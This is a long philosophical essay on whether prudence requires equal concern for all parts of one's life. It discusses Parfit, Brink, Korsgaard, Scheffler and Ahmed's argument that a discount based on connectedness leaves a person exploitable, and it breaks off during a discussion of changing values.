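The argument relies on a contrast with utilitarianism, which requires people to accept losses whenever others gain more. Rawls objected that utilitarians treat a whole society as if it were a single person, who can sensibly trade off losses and gains within her own life. The libertarian Robert Nozick made a similar objection. People sometimes accept pain for the sake of a greater benefit to themselves, but a society is not a further being that experiences both one citizen's loss and another's gain, so the citizen who loses gets nothing in return.

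Brink takes from this the principle that a sacrifice needs compensation. Someone who makes a sacrifice for her own later benefit is compensated automatically, but someone who makes one for a stranger gets nothing unless the stranger gives something back. This would explain why prudence requires the 25-year-old to save for herself at 65 but not for somebody else's old age.

Personal identity would also explain why a woman's concern for all parts of her life should be equal. She is the same person at 65 as at 25, and identity has no degrees, so a benefit at 65 repays her for a burden at 25 as fully as a benefit at 26 would. This defence of equal concern relies on identity itself, because if repayment depended on how much she still had in common with her earlier self, the argument would support Parfit's discount instead.

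### An attack from two sides

Sidgwick found it equally self-evident that nobody should prefer their own smaller good to the greater good of another person. Prudence is neutral about when a benefit comes, but not about who receives it. Sidgwick saw that if utilitarians have to explain why anyone should give up happiness for somebody else, egoists should have to answer the question, "Why should I sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one in the future?"

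Parfit developed this into the main argument of the second part of *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose the woman can produce 10 units of welfare for herself today, 12 for herself at 65, or 15 for a stranger. A utilitarian tells her to help the stranger. A defender of prudence replies that the stranger's benefit is not hers, and that a reason can have force for one person but not for another. But someone else can then say that the benefit at 65 is not hers now, and that a reason can likewise have force at one time but not at another. If the defender answers that it doesn't matter when a benefit comes, the utilitarian will ask why it matters who receives it.

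| View | Does it matter when the benefit comes? | Does it matter who gets it? | What she should choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full neutrality | No | No | 15 units for the stranger |
| Prudence | No | Yes | 12 units for herself at 65 |
| Concern for one's present interest only | Yes | Yes | 10 units for herself today |

Prudence is in the middle row, and its critics say that this position is unstable. Someone who agrees with them can move to either of the other two positions.

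Thomas Nagel moved towards full neutrality in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He regarded reasons as timeless, and held that prudence therefore requires people to promote whatever there will be reason to promote. If the woman will have a reason at 65 to keep warm, that reason already bears on what she does at 25. Nagel thought that someone who denies this fails to see the present as just one time among others. He then argued that someone who denies that other people's interests give her reasons makes a parallel mistake by failing to see herself as just one person among others.

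Nagel doubted that we should simply add up everybody's interests, but Brink thinks the parallel between times and persons commits him to it. If equal concern over time allows a large gain at 65 to outweigh a small loss at 25, equal concern for persons should allow a large gain to one person to outweigh a small loss to another. This makes Nagel's argument awkward for a defender of prudence, because it gives a woman of 25 the same reason to care about a stranger of 65 as about herself at 65, and the stranger may need her money more.

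The present-aim theory does not require equal concern for one's whole life, because it holds that what people have reason to do depends on what they care about when they act. Brink discusses a narrow version, which he calls presentism, on which only a person's present interests count. Parfit's version is wider, because a person's present aims can include her own old age or the good of other people. A 25-year-old who now cares about being comfortable at 65 has a reason to save. If she doesn't care, she has no such reason, unless her indifference is itself irrational, which Parfit's critical version allows.

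Adams found Parfit's arguments about time "much less persuasive" than a simpler objection, that people can rationally pursue some aims even when doing so is worse for them. This could also justify spending the pension money. Perhaps the woman gives a toothache at 65 as much weight as one today, but thinks making a great record is worth a poorer old age. In that case she is not discounting her later self. A defender of equal concern can accept her choice if they give up the claim that people must always do what is best for themselves.

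Sidgwick himself answered the challenge by claiming that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", so each person is concerned with her own existence in a way that she is not concerned with anyone else's. But he also considered Hume's view that the self is only a connected series of feelings. If Hume were right, he asked, why should one part of the series be more concerned with another part than with some other series?

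Interpreters disagree about how far Sidgwick meant this to go. Brink thinks Sidgwick found the challenge unanswerable only on Hume's view of the self. According to *Prudence and Perdurance*, a paper on whether persons made of temporal parts can have reasons to be prudent, Sidgwick saw a similar problem even for persons not made of such parts. Sidgwick's text gives some support to each reading. He says that prudence should not go unchallenged "from the point of view, indeed, of abstract philosophy", and only then says that Hume's followers cannot dismiss the question. He drops the subject on the ground that, according to common sense, there is no need to give people reasons for pursuing their own interest. That is a poor answer to Parfit, who held a reductionism close to Hume's view and was not relying on common sense.

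### Whether the person or a part of her acts

Brink defends prudence as a middle position between concern only for one's present self and equal concern for everyone. He argues that a person who makes a sacrifice now for her own later benefit is compensated, while a person who makes one for someone else is not. An opponent can object that when a woman saves money at 25 for use at 65, her younger self makes the sacrifice and her older self gets the money. If a stranger's gain does not compensate me for my loss, it is not obvious why my later self's gain should compensate my present self.

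Brink first replies that this would not justify impatience even if it were right. People who object to sacrificing one person for another usually want a fair distribution between them, and don't think that each may ignore the rest. If periods of a life were like separate people, the natural conclusion would be fairness between periods. Suppose the woman will have 70 units of welfare in youth and 30 in old age, and that a savings plan would take ten units from her youth and add eight to her old age. Under Sidgwick's principle she should reject the plan, because it lowers her total from 100 to 98, but under a principle that puts the worst-off period first she should accept it, because it raises that period from 30 to 38. Treating periods like people can therefore require more saving than equal concern does.

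A presentist will be unmoved, since she never agreed that the claims of other periods bind her now. So Brink also asks what smaller thing than a person could be the agent. An instantaneous time-slice does not last long enough to act or to benefit from anything done earlier. Longer segments do, but there are too many of them. A single moment in the woman's life belongs to her 26th year, to her twenties, to the years of the band and to indefinitely many other stretches, and nothing determines which of them must be compensated. Many of the things people value, such as finishing a worthwhile project, also require a being that lasts. Brink compares the segments to the strands of a rope, which we can pick out even though the rope is the obvious thing to talk about.

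Brink is surely right that time-slices of a person don't carry out long-term plans such as saving for a pension. But a reductionist can agree that the whole person acts and still hold that what a person has reason to do at 25 depends on how she is related at 25 to the various parts of her future. To rule this out, Brink needs the further premise that a person's reasons are not relative to any time in her life, which present-aim theorists deny.

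The appeal to compensation also depends on identity being what matters. Before the operation, the triplet whose two hemispheres go into his two brothers' heads might work overtime to pay for the care of both resulting people. He will be neither of them, so if repayment requires identity, his sacrifice is as uncompensated as a gift to a stranger. Anyone who accepts Parfit's verdict on the case will find that hard to believe. Brink concedes in a note that such reasoning may lead us to give primary importance to continuity rather than identity. He could then say that continuity is enough for repayment. But he would have to explain why it is enough for full repayment however little connectedness remains, and a reductionist who values connectedness can deny that it is.

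### One body and one life to lead

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard (1989) argues that people have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent over time, even if Parfit is right about the metaphysics. She does not ask which facts about identity justify concern for the future.

Korsgaard begins with what makes someone a single agent at a given moment. After surgeons cut the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain, each half can sometimes work separately. One such patient reached out to hug his wife with one arm and tried to fend her off with the other. The two halves have to agree because they share one body, and neither would achieve anything if they kept sending the limbs contradictory orders. She thinks that everyone's conflicting desires put them in the same position. When people deliberate, they also think of themselves as choosing between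 their desires for reasons, rather than waiting to see which desire wins.

Different agents might occupy the same body in succession, so a lasting body is not enough to make a lasting agent. Korsgaard adds that most of what people care about takes time. Careers, friendships and families make sense only over years, and people who pursue them already treat themselves as continuing. "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," she writes, reversing the usual explanation.

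Korsgaard thinks that asking why a woman at 25 should cooperate with her 65-year-old self assumes that the present self has its own reasons before the later self is considered. Even a trivial action extends some way into the future. Someone who thinks of herself as carrying out a plan of life has to identify with her future in order to be who she is now, so a "merely present self" is not a clear idea.

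Korsgaard prefers comparing persons to states rather than to nations. A nation, in her usage, rests on shared history and traditions, while a state has a constitution and a way of making decisions, which people on the same territory need if they are to act together. A state does not need a deep entity underlying it. She accepts that agents come in different sizes, including corporations, and that another technology might change the basic unit. Nagel had imagined a society that replicates people in new matter every year once they pass thirty. Korsgaard would count a series of these replicas as one person, because it could carry out plans and keep up relationships.

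Reductionists can accept nearly all of this, and Korsgaard herself says that the unity of a life is "forced upon us, although not deeply". That unity depends on a shared body and the desire for long-term plans and relationships. A 2007 post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera describes an imaginary person, Mini, who never projects herself beyond the present moment. On the post's assumption that persons are voluntary associations, Mini has no future of her own to be biased against. She is biased against the other people who will later inhabit her body, so her bias is between persons, not between times.

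Views that build identity out of concern repeatedly lead to this strange result. *Prudence and Perdurance* gives the example of Jeremy, who at 13 does not care at all what happens to him at 89. On a simple view of this kind, there are two Jeremys, one of whom ceases to exist before old age. Nobody could neglect their own future through complete indifference, because a future they were completely indifferent to would not be theirs. Korsgaard can avoid this by putting more weight on the shared body, but then she has to explain why Mini, who wants nothing from the later occupants of that body, has any reason to cooperate with them.

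Real people are not much like Mini. The 25-year-old has plans, which give her reasons to look after her hands, her hearing and her friendships for as long as the band might last. But these plans don't give her a reason to care as much about comfort at 65 as about comfort at 26. Similarly, a state can have a single government and still spend too little on its pensioners. To justify equal concern, Korsgaard would need to show that being one agent requires giving equal weight to every part of one's life. A reductionist can accept that a person is one agent over a lifetime and still deny that this requires equal weight.

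Her account may even count against equal concern. She thinks beliefs and desires that people have actively arrived at are more truly their own than those that merely arose in them, and that great changes preserve people's identity if they result from their own actions. When wholly external forces change someone, the continuity that matters is lost. Much of what happens between 25 and 65 falls between these cases, so on her account some later selves might be more fully the woman's own than others.

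### Prudence for a person made of stages

*Prudence and Perdurance* disagrees with Brink about who acts. It adopts perdurantism, the view that persons extend through time as roads extend through space, with different parts at different times. It argues that the whole person is a poor candidate for having reasons to act, because a person's beliefs and desires are usually wildly inconsistent over a whole life. Instantaneous slices of a person are also poor candidates, for the reason Brink gives. The paper therefore assigns reasons to "agent-stages", clusters of temporal parts that last long enough to deliberate.

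On this view, a person's stage at 25 is not identical with the stage at 65, so identity can't give one a reason to help the other. The paper tries to derive a reason from desires alone. It starts from the claim that to be an agent, something must have some desires that only a later stage can satisfy. Even a pianist who cares only about playing at a gala in three years must want to survive, eat and move around in the meantime, and her next stage has to satisfy some of those desires. So she has a reason to promote at least some of that stage's well-being.

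*Prudence and Perdurance* appeals to anticipation to extend concern from the next stage to distant ones. Someone who is about to sit down anticipates sitting. If she learned that she would spill hot coffee on her leg while sitting, she would anticipate the burn too. The next stage will anticipate what happens to its own successor, and nobody wants to anticipate feeling dread. So reasons for concern pass back along the chain from later stages to earlier ones.

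The paper also uses the principle that people should now share the desires they expect to have later, unless they expect those desires to come from irrationality or lost evidence. In one example, Freddie violates this principle. He pays a dollar on Monday to have kangaroo instead of beef for dinner on Wednesday, though he expects to change his mind on Tuesday and pay another dollar to switch back. He ends up with beef and two dollars poorer. The paper acknowledges that the principle is controversial.

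The argument's proponents acknowledge that it gives each stage only some reason to promote some part of each later stage's well-being, and that critics can still reject the claims about anticipation or the theory of welfare that parts of it use. They doubt that desires alone could support a requirement to promote a later stage's overall well-being. Even that requirement would fall short of equal concern, because one can promote the welfare of all one's later stages while favouring the near ones.

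Personal desires give a person some reason to care about her own future. Most parents want their children to be looked after, and they also want to do it themselves. The second desire ties a parent to her own future more closely than the first. But how far ahead such desires extend varies from person to person, and a 25-year-old may have very few that concern her life at 65.

### Near bias and future bias

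Much of the recent debate is about near bias and future bias. Near-biased people prefer pleasures to come sooner and pains to come later. Future-biased people prefer their pleasures to be in the future and their pains to be in the past. Most people would rather have had two hours of pain yesterday than have one hour tomorrow, although this means more pain in total.

Philosophers have usually condemned near bias and tolerated future bias. Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan argued in 2015 that anyone who rejects near bias should also be neutral between past and future. Sullivan developed the case in her book *Time Biases* (2018). *Bias Towards the Future* describes one argument for this view, which extends Sidgwick and Rawls's objection that near bias is arbitrary. If it is arbitrary to care less about a pain because it is further away, it seems just as arbitrary to care less about it because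 it is over. Critics also describe situations in which a future-biased person who dislikes risk will make a series of choices that leaves her worse off whatever happens. According to *No tears for spilt milk*, a thesis on future bias, arguments by Sullivan and others have made neutrality widely accepted.

Complete neutrality has some surprising consequences. The Roman poet Lucretius argued that since nobody minds not having existed before birth, nobody should mind not existing after death. Brink points out that people who regret that they will die could equally well use the symmetry between the two periods to conclude that they should also regret not having been born earlier.

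Greene and Sullivan start from the irrationality of near bias and conclude that future bias is irrational too. Someone who is more confident that it makes sense to be glad when a painful operation is over could instead conclude that timing is not always arbitrary. The usual case against near bias would then need more support.

The charge of arbitrariness applies only to discounting for mere distance in time, which Parfit had already granted is no reason to care less. He based his discount on the loss of psychological connections. He could therefore accept Sidgwick's principle in its narrowest form, that a difference of earlier and later is not in itself a reason for more or less concern. Brink replies that neutrality demands equal concern for all parts of a life, which also excludes a discount for reduced connectedness. Most defenders understand neutrality this way, but this stronger demand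 needs support from compensation or agency, because the argument against arbitrary dates does not establish it.

Dale Dorsey accepts neutrality but argues that its traditional defences do not defeat a rival form of prudence, which permits people to favour their near future over their far future. He thinks this rival has a powerful rationale. His own argument for neutrality relies on reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, that people have towards themselves. This approach seems promising, since a woman of 65 who can't afford to heat her flat might well resent what she did at 25. But any argument of this kind needs the resentment to be justified, and Parfit's supporters will say that it is justified only if she was wrong to discount her far future.

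### Leading a life without neutrality

Scheffler's *One Life to Lead* (2025) is the fullest recent attack on neutrality. In passages quoted by the blog Esoteric Revue (2025), he argues that people who thoroughly absorbed temporal neutrality would find it harder to form and keep the relationships they most value, and that rationality does not generally require neutrality. He also thinks that dividing attitudes into neutral and biased ones misrepresents how people live through time. He is sympathetic to future bias because it is so deeply embedded in human life that removing it would damage much else that people care about, but he does not try to prove that it is rational.

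Nagel reviewed Scheffler's book for the London Review of Books in 2026 and largely agreed with it. A coming pain belongs to what Scheffler calls a person's "deliberative landscape", because she may be able to prevent it or prepare for it. A past pain calls for no action, and relief is a fitting way to recognise that it was bad. Scheffler's other main example is grief. The dead person stays dead, so the reason for grief does not seem to shrink, yet people think it right that grief should fade. Scheffler explains this by saying that grief interrupts the forward-looking business of leading a life, and that the reasons to lead it, which never went away, gradually prevail. Scheffler is also deeply puzzled by how people can be confined to the present and yet have lives that extend through time. Nagel found this less puzzling, because he thought Scheffler's own descriptions of memory and emotion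 show that the present is not so confining.

A defender of neutrality can accept that grief fades. An earlier post on Philosophy, et cetera distinguishes feelings from preferences. People don't later regret having felt excited before a show, but they do regret having chosen a small pleasure sooner over a greater one later. A widow could approve, at every age, of a life in which she mourns deeply and then recovers. This reply works for grief but not for the wish that one's pains be in the past, because that wish is a preference.

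Tyler Cowen, on the blog Marginal Revolution, suggests that neutrality might apply only when everything else about the two times is equal. He acknowledges that if "everything else" includes every difference between past and future, the principle becomes trivial. Cowen also asks what discount rate Scheffler would use. A rate of zero is just neutrality, and if the rate is three per cent, Scheffler should say so and defend it. The question is fair for pensions, where people have to weigh one date against another, but a little unfair to someone who doubts that one formula could cover grief, gratitude and the wish for a pain to be over. Cowen wants neutrality above all for judgements about the welfare of a whole society, and thinks that a single life needs several perspectives that we cannot fully compare.

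Not all of Scheffler's critics think he goes too far. In *All in good time*, Martin (2026) suggests that there are more fundamental reasons to reject Parfit's endorsement of neutrality than those that come from relationships.

Even if Scheffler is right about the past, his account does little to justify the 25-year-old in discounting her distant future. She can still affect what happens to her at 26 and at 65, so she can deliberate about both. His account explains why a past pain differs from a future one, but not why a pain next year should count for more than one in forty years.

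## The discount rate that connectedness implies and whether it is coherent

Parfit thought that concern for a later self may fall as psychological connections weaken, but he never said how fast. Ahmed put the idea into a formula and concluded that a person who discounts this way will usually be *exploitable*. Someone could offer her a series of trades that she would willingly accept one by one, but that together would leave her worse off at some time and better off at none.

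### A formula for the discount

Let Conn(T) be the proportion of a person's present psychological states, weighted by importance, that still connect her directly to herself T days from now. The simplest way to tie concern to connectedness is to make it proportional. The value she now gives to a delay from T1 to T2 is then

V(T1, T2) = Conn(T2) / Conn(T1).

This is the amount of welfare at T1 that she would now accept in place of one unit at T2. If half of her states connect her to herself in a year, and a tenth connect her to herself in five years, the value is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, so she would give up a unit of welfare in five years for anything over a fifth of a unit in one year.

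The 25-year-old in the toy model keeps 70 per cent of her states each decade, so every ten-year delay has the same discount factor, 0.7, whether it runs from 25 to 35 or from 55 to 65. The factor is no longer constant if her states fade at different rates. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, contrasts his memory of scratching his nose two minutes ago, which will soon be gone, with his memory of a close friend's message about when her baby is due, which he expects to keep for years.

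Ahmed compares this mixture to a lump made of equal numbers of polonium-212 and uranium-235 atoms. Polonium decays very quickly and uranium very slowly, so the lump loses its original atoms fast at first, then more slowly once nearly everything left is uranium.

His worked example concerns an imaginary woman, Alice, whose psychology consists half of memories and half of character traits, by weight. Each day she loses half of the memories and a fifth of the traits. If she starts with 100 points of connection, they run down like this:

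| Day | Memories left | Traits left | Total | Total divided by the previous day's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | |
| 1 | 25 | 40 | 65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 32 | 44.5 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 25.6 | 31.9 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.80 |

Seen from day 0, the delay from day 1 to day 2 has a value of 0.68, and the equally long delay from day 2 to day 3 has one of 0.72. Each figure in the last column is an average of the survival rates for memories (0.5) and traits (0.8), weighted by how much of each was left the day before. On day 1, memories make up 38.5 per cent of what remains, so the average is 0.385 × 0.5 + 0.615 × 0.8, or about 0.68. As memories make up less of what remains, the average rises towards 0.8. Alice is therefore more impatient about a short delay in the near future than about the same delay further off.

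Ahmed admits that these rates are far too fast for real people, but the same thing happens over decades. Suppose that half of the 25-year-old's states, by weight, are memories and tastes, of which she loses 50 per cent each decade, and the other half are traits and convictions, of which she loses only 10 per cent. Over the first decade she loses 30 per cent, as in the toy model, but by 65, 36 per cent of her states remain instead of 24. The $326 that her $100 would grow into is then worth about $117 to her at 25, not $78, so she would save after all. Two people with the same losses over the first ten years can therefore make opposite decisions about a pension.

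### A loss from two willing trades

Ahmed calls a discount *delay-consistent* if all delays of the same length have the same value, however far off they are. Alice's discount is not delay-consistent. Ahmed also assumes *stationarity*, which means that a person's attitude to the future is the same on every date. So on day 1, Alice will regard days 2 and 3 exactly as she regarded days 1 and 2 on day 0.

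Suppose she expects 60 units of welfare on day 2 and 60 on day 3. On day 0, she values a day-3 unit at about 0.72 of a day-2 unit, so ten day-3 units are worth about 7.2 day-2 units to her. Someone offers her ten extra units on day 3 in exchange for seven of her units on day 2. She accepts, and now expects 53 on day 2 and 70 on day 3.

A day later, day 2 is only one day away, and she now values a day-3 unit at about 0.68 of a day-2 unit, down from before. Ten day-3 units are therefore worth just over 6.8 day-2 units to her, so she accepts again when the trader offers 6.9 for them. She ends up with 59.9 units on day 2 and 60 on day 3. She has lost a tenth of a unit and gained nothing in return, although she judged each trade to be good when she made it. Someone with equal concern for both days would have accepted the first offer and refused the second, ending with 53 and 70.

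The loss is small because the two values are close. Ahmed's own illustration uses 0.8 and 0.2, and there Alice falls from 60 units on each of two days to 50. He adds that she will accept both offers even if she foresees them. He suggests that people who buy annual gym memberships and then hardly go may be an everyday case, though the economists who studied them thought they might instead have overestimated how often they would exercise.

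### Why only a constant rate is safe

The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if a person always applies the same discount to a given delay, whatever the date, she can avoid such losses only by discounting *exponentially*, that is, by the same proportion for each unit of time. Many machine-learning systems discount delayed reward this way.

Delay consistency leads to exponential discounting. Suppose a one-day delay always multiplies value by β, whenever it begins. A unit tomorrow is then worth β now, a unit the day after is worth β × β, and a unit in T days is worth β to the power T. A delay from T1 to T2 multiplies value by β to the power (T2 − T1), which depends only on the delay's length. As time passes, two future dates keep the same value relative to each other, so a trade between them that looked bad yesterday will not look good today. Equal concern is the special case in which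 β is 1.

A discount proportional to connectedness is exponential only if connectedness falls by a constant proportion in each period. Ahmed proves that connectedness never falls this way if some of a person's connections fade faster than others, provided that each connection decays at a fixed rate and each kind has some weight. Giving fleeting memories very little weight reduces the possible loss from exploitation but does not eliminate it. Ahmed thinks Parfit's argument would be seriously limited if it supported an unexploitable discount only for beings whose memories and characters fade at the same rate.

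One objection is that nobody knows these rates. An ordinary person might guess that her connections as a whole decline by a steady percentage, and then her discount would be exponential. Ahmed replies that Parfit was describing what people may reasonably care about, not how they deliberate, so his standard must also work for someone who does know the rates. Besides, Alice doesn't need to know the rates, only that character usually outlasts everyday memories, which most people already know.

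### Adding a weight for continuity

Parfit held that continuity matters as well as connectedness. Continuity does not fade during a normal life, so including it might steady the discount. Ahmed considers giving continuity a fixed weight λ, between 0 and 1, so that Alice's concern for herself at T is (1 − λ) × Conn(T) + λ for as long as she lives.

Giving weight to continuity raises Alice's concern for every later date, but it makes the problem more widespread. Continuity acts like one more connection that never fades, like a lump of inert metal added to the polonium and uranium. With λ at a half, Alice's discount factor is 0.88 from day 1 to day 2 and 0.91 from day 2 to day 3, so the mismatch remains. Even the 25-year-old in the original toy model, whose states all fade at one rate, becomes exploitable. Her discount factor was 0.7 for every decade, but with half the weight on continuity it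 is 0.85, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92 for successive decades.

Continuity could instead be a condition that a later self must meet to count at all. Alice would then meet it throughout her life, so it would not discount her concern for any later self. Ahmed also considers weighting each later date by Alice's confidence that she will still be continuous with whoever receives the benefit. That discount may well be exponential, but it reflects only her uncertainty and would disappear if she were sure to survive. Defenders of equal concern already accept discounting for uncertainty.

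### Whether attitudes must look the same from every date

Ahmed's argument depends on stationarity, and he describes a discount that avoids exploitation by violating stationarity. A person might become more patient with age, at exactly the rate needed to stop her preferences from reversing as dates draw closer. But he asks why the mere length of her past should affect how much she cares about her future, which nothing in Parfit's view explains.

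Pettigrew answers that the date need not matter in itself. Suppose that 1 March is an ordinary day for Alice, and by 2 March she has forgotten most of it. On 1 September she starts a new job, or her first child is born. Much more of what is in her mind that day will survive into the next, so on Parfit's view she has reason on 1 September to care more about 2 September than she had on 1 March to care about 2 March. It is not superstitious for her discount to differ between the two dates, because her connections differ.

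There is some evidence that people's attitudes shift in this way, though not for this reason. Callender's *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* reports an experiment by Janssens and colleagues in rural Nigeria, which offered people a choice between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones on two separate occasions. More participants violated stationarity (which Callender calls "invariance") than violated delay consistency. The results make stationarity a poor assumption about how people choose, but they are little evidence of what a rational person would do, because the experiment concerned money rather than welfare and some participants had lost income between the two occasions.

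Pettigrew's point defeats the claim that rationality requires stationarity, but he recognises that it doesn't protect the discounter from exploitation. Some people's days are much alike, and their discounts will be stationary and exploitable. Pettigrew also proves that, with or without stationarity, a person is exploitable whenever the relative value she gives to two future dates changes as they approach.

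A connectedness discount would avoid these reversals only by coincidence. On Monday, Alice's concern for Wednesday and Thursday depends on how many of Monday's states will survive until each of those days. On Tuesday, it depends on how many of Tuesday's states will survive, and some of those are new. The relative value of Wednesday and Thursday would stay the same only if the new states faded between those days in the same proportion as the older ones that have lasted. But new impressions generally fade faster than memories that have already survived for a while. An eventful life will make the reversals less regular, but there is no reason to expect it to remove them.

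### Whether exploitability shows irrationality

Pettigrew's second reply is more important. He accepts that many connectedness discounters are exploitable and denies that this makes them irrational.

Anyone whose preferences change can be exploited, whatever caused the change. In Pettigrew's example, as in Freddie's dinner, someone pays twice. In the morning he pays a friend a little for a ticket to *Hamilton* instead of taking a free one to *In the Heights*, and in the afternoon he pays a little more to switch to the ticket he could have had for free. If being open to such a loss made a person irrational, it would be irrational ever to change one's mind about which show to see.

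The loss also depends on someone offering Alice two particular trades, in the right order and at the right prices. Callender adds that the trader would need to know in advance that her preferences will shift and at what prices she will deal, and that Alice may reasonably expect never to meet such a person.

Philosophers use similar arguments about degrees of belief. A man who is 90 per cent confident that Andi is under five feet tall, but only 40 per cent confident that Andi is under six feet, will accept a pair of bets that together are certain to lose him money. Pettigrew thinks this man really is irrational, but for a further reason. Averaged over all the bets he might face, some other set of beliefs would serve him better however tall Andi is. We can't make the same comparison when preferences change, because we have no fixed standard for judging the results. A person who had preferred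 *In the Heights* all day would have avoided the double payment. But if she couldn't have switched in the afternoon, she would have chosen the ticket that Pettigrew liked less in the morning.

This reply is more convincing for the 25-year-old than for Alice. The 25-year-old's aims and tastes can change so much over twenty years that it would be odd to hold her to her old preferences. Callender gives the example of someone who explains that he bought a bright orange car because he had wanted one ten years earlier. Alice's preference reverses within a day, and she need not have changed her mind about anything except how to rank two days that have both come closer. Still, the conflict is between the weights she uses on day 0 and those she uses on day 1, and we need a further principle to show that the two sets must agree.

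### Hedden's denial that rationality links a person's times

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden rejects every such principle. He holds that the attitudes a person should have at one time don't depend directly on her attitudes at other times, and that her beliefs about her own past and future attitudes should play the same role as her beliefs about other people's. "Time-slice" here just means the person at a moment, and he doesn't assume that people are made of temporal parts.

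Part of Hedden's case comes from puzzles about identity. Suppose a machine in New York scans and destroys a woman's body, and identical copies appear in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. But if the Los Angeles copy learns something new, we can work out what she should believe from the evidence she has, without settling who she is. Hedden concludes that the requirements of rationality do not refer to identity over time. He adds that being rational means responding sensibly to one's perspective, which consists of one's present mental state.

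The paper deals only with belief, but Hedden's treatment of exploitation carries over to Alice. He compares it to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Alice on day 0 and Alice on day 1 are in just this position. Here is how each would rank the four possible outcomes:

| Trades accepted | Welfare on days 2 and 3 | Rank on day 0 | Rank on day 1 |
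|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 and 60 | 2nd | 2nd |
| Only the day-0 trade | 53 and 70 | 1st | 4th |
| Only the day-1 trade | 66.9 and 50 | 4th | 1st |
| Both | 59.9 and 60 | 3rd | 3rd |

On each day, accepting that day's trade is better by her ranking that day, whatever she does on the other day. Yet on both days she would rather make neither trade than both. Most people don't think that two prisoners who betray each other must be irrational, and Hedden sees no reason to apply a different standard to one person's choices at two times.

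Hedden had applied this reasoning to action in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012). He argued that a person's options at any moment are only the decisions she can make at that moment. On day 0, Alice can decide about the first trade, but she cannot make the decision about the second until day 1. Since nobody ever chooses the whole sequence, he thinks the sequence cannot be irrational. So if a bias about time leads someone to make a series of choices that leaves her worse off, he thinks this does not show that the bias is irrational.

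Other philosophers think he has gone too far. *A Reply to the Synchronist* argues that rationality can govern processes that take time, such as reasoning. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that we need at least one requirement that applies across times, namely to fill in the details of our incomplete plans. This seems right about saving for retirement, since a person who decides at 25 to save and never chooses a fund has failed at something, even if she had no blameworthy attitude at any one moment. But a requirement to complete plans would not by itself forbid reconsidering them, as Alice does when she makes her second trade.

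### A discount that avoids the problem

Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, distinguishes structural requirements of rationality, which concern whether attitudes fit together, from substantive ones, which concern whether there are good reasons for them. Arguments from exploitation concern structure and are a poor guide to reasons. A woman who cares 5 per cent less about each successive year, merely because it is later, passes Ahmed's test. So does someone who cares half as much about each week as about the one before, though Callender says that exponential discounters in general may be following a plan that leads to certain ruin. Parfit and Sidgwick both rejected pure time preference, yet it passes the test at any constant rate, while a discount with a reason behind it fails.

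Even if exploitability were irrational, Ahmed's argument would rule out only a discount that follows connectedness exactly. Parfit defended a permission to care less, and a person may discount less than it allows. The 25-year-old whose memories and tastes lose 50 per cent each decade while her traits and convictions lose 10 per cent could discount by a constant 10 per cent a decade. Her concern would then never fall by a larger proportion than her connectedness over any period, and nobody could exploit her. But she would give a benefit at 65 about 66 per cent of the weight of one at 25, so the $326 would be worth about $214 to her and she would certainly save. If continuity also counts, the constant discount has to be smaller still, and it approaches zero as the period gets longer.

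If she follows connectedness exactly, she will sometimes go back on her own plans. At 25, she values a unit of welfare at 65 about 0.84 times as much as a unit at 55, so she would agree to give up 0.8 of a unit at 55 for a full unit at 65. At 45, if her states still fade at the same rates, that ratio will be only about 0.76, and she would pay a little to cancel the agreement. A pension company that charged for both signing up and cancelling could profit from her. At 25 she therefore has a reason to choose a pension that she cannot alter at 45, even though she knows she will want to.

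## When a later self will have different values

A woman who fixes the terms of her pension at 25 is guarding against a change in how she weighs one date against another. Her values may also change. For instance, if she signs the lifelong agreement for a share in the farmhouse studio, she expects that at 65 she will wish she hadn't.

If the agreement would leave her cold and short of money in old age, equal concern requires her to count that in full now. But equal concern only determines how much weight she should give goods and harms once she knows what they are. It doesn't determine whether owning part of a studio is a harm to someone who has come to think that the band was a waste of her youth. The 65-year-old may have realized that the ambition was childish, or she may no longer appreciate something good.

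A desire-fulfilment theory of welfare seems to give full weight today to what the woman will want at 65. *Prudence* (Bricker 1980) describes a prudent person as someone who has always acted so as best to coordinate and satisfy his past, present and future desires. But this view also gives full weight to everything she used to want, and Parfit showed why that is awkward. He imagined working for fifty years to save Venice, paying regularly into a fund for the city, and then losing all interest because of a new passion. If desires count equally whenever he has them, the fifty-year desire may outweigh everything he will want in his few remaining years, and it would be irrational for him to stop paying. Most people would say that he can stop. If their only reason is that the desire is past, they accept that it matters when someone has a desire, and they need another argument for giving future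 desires full weight.

### Values and mere preferences

Thomas Nagel, who held that reasons are timeless, saw no difficulty for prudence when people are indifferent to changes in their preferences. He was less sure about changes of principle. As *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* quotes him, a person may expect that he will one day accept principles about what counts as a reason "which he now finds pernicious", and that he will then find his present values pernicious. Prudence requires him to promote whatever there will be reason to promote, but he and his later self disagree about what that is. Nagel doubted that the man's present beliefs give him any grounds for judging what he will have reason to do later. If they don't, he thought, the requirement of prudence may not apply to the case.

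Parfit's distinction between two kinds of desire limits the problem. Some desires depend on a judgement about what is worth wanting, and a person who loses one has usually changed his mind, as when a man gives up hunting because he has come to think it cruel. Other desires come and go without any such judgement. Between the ages of seven and 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet. He later lost the desire, but never decided that poetry was less worthwhile than he had thought.

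When a preference involves no judgement, it is hard to see why a present preference should have special authority over a later one. If the woman drinks coffee now and expects to prefer tea at 65, she should not stock her retirement flat with coffee.

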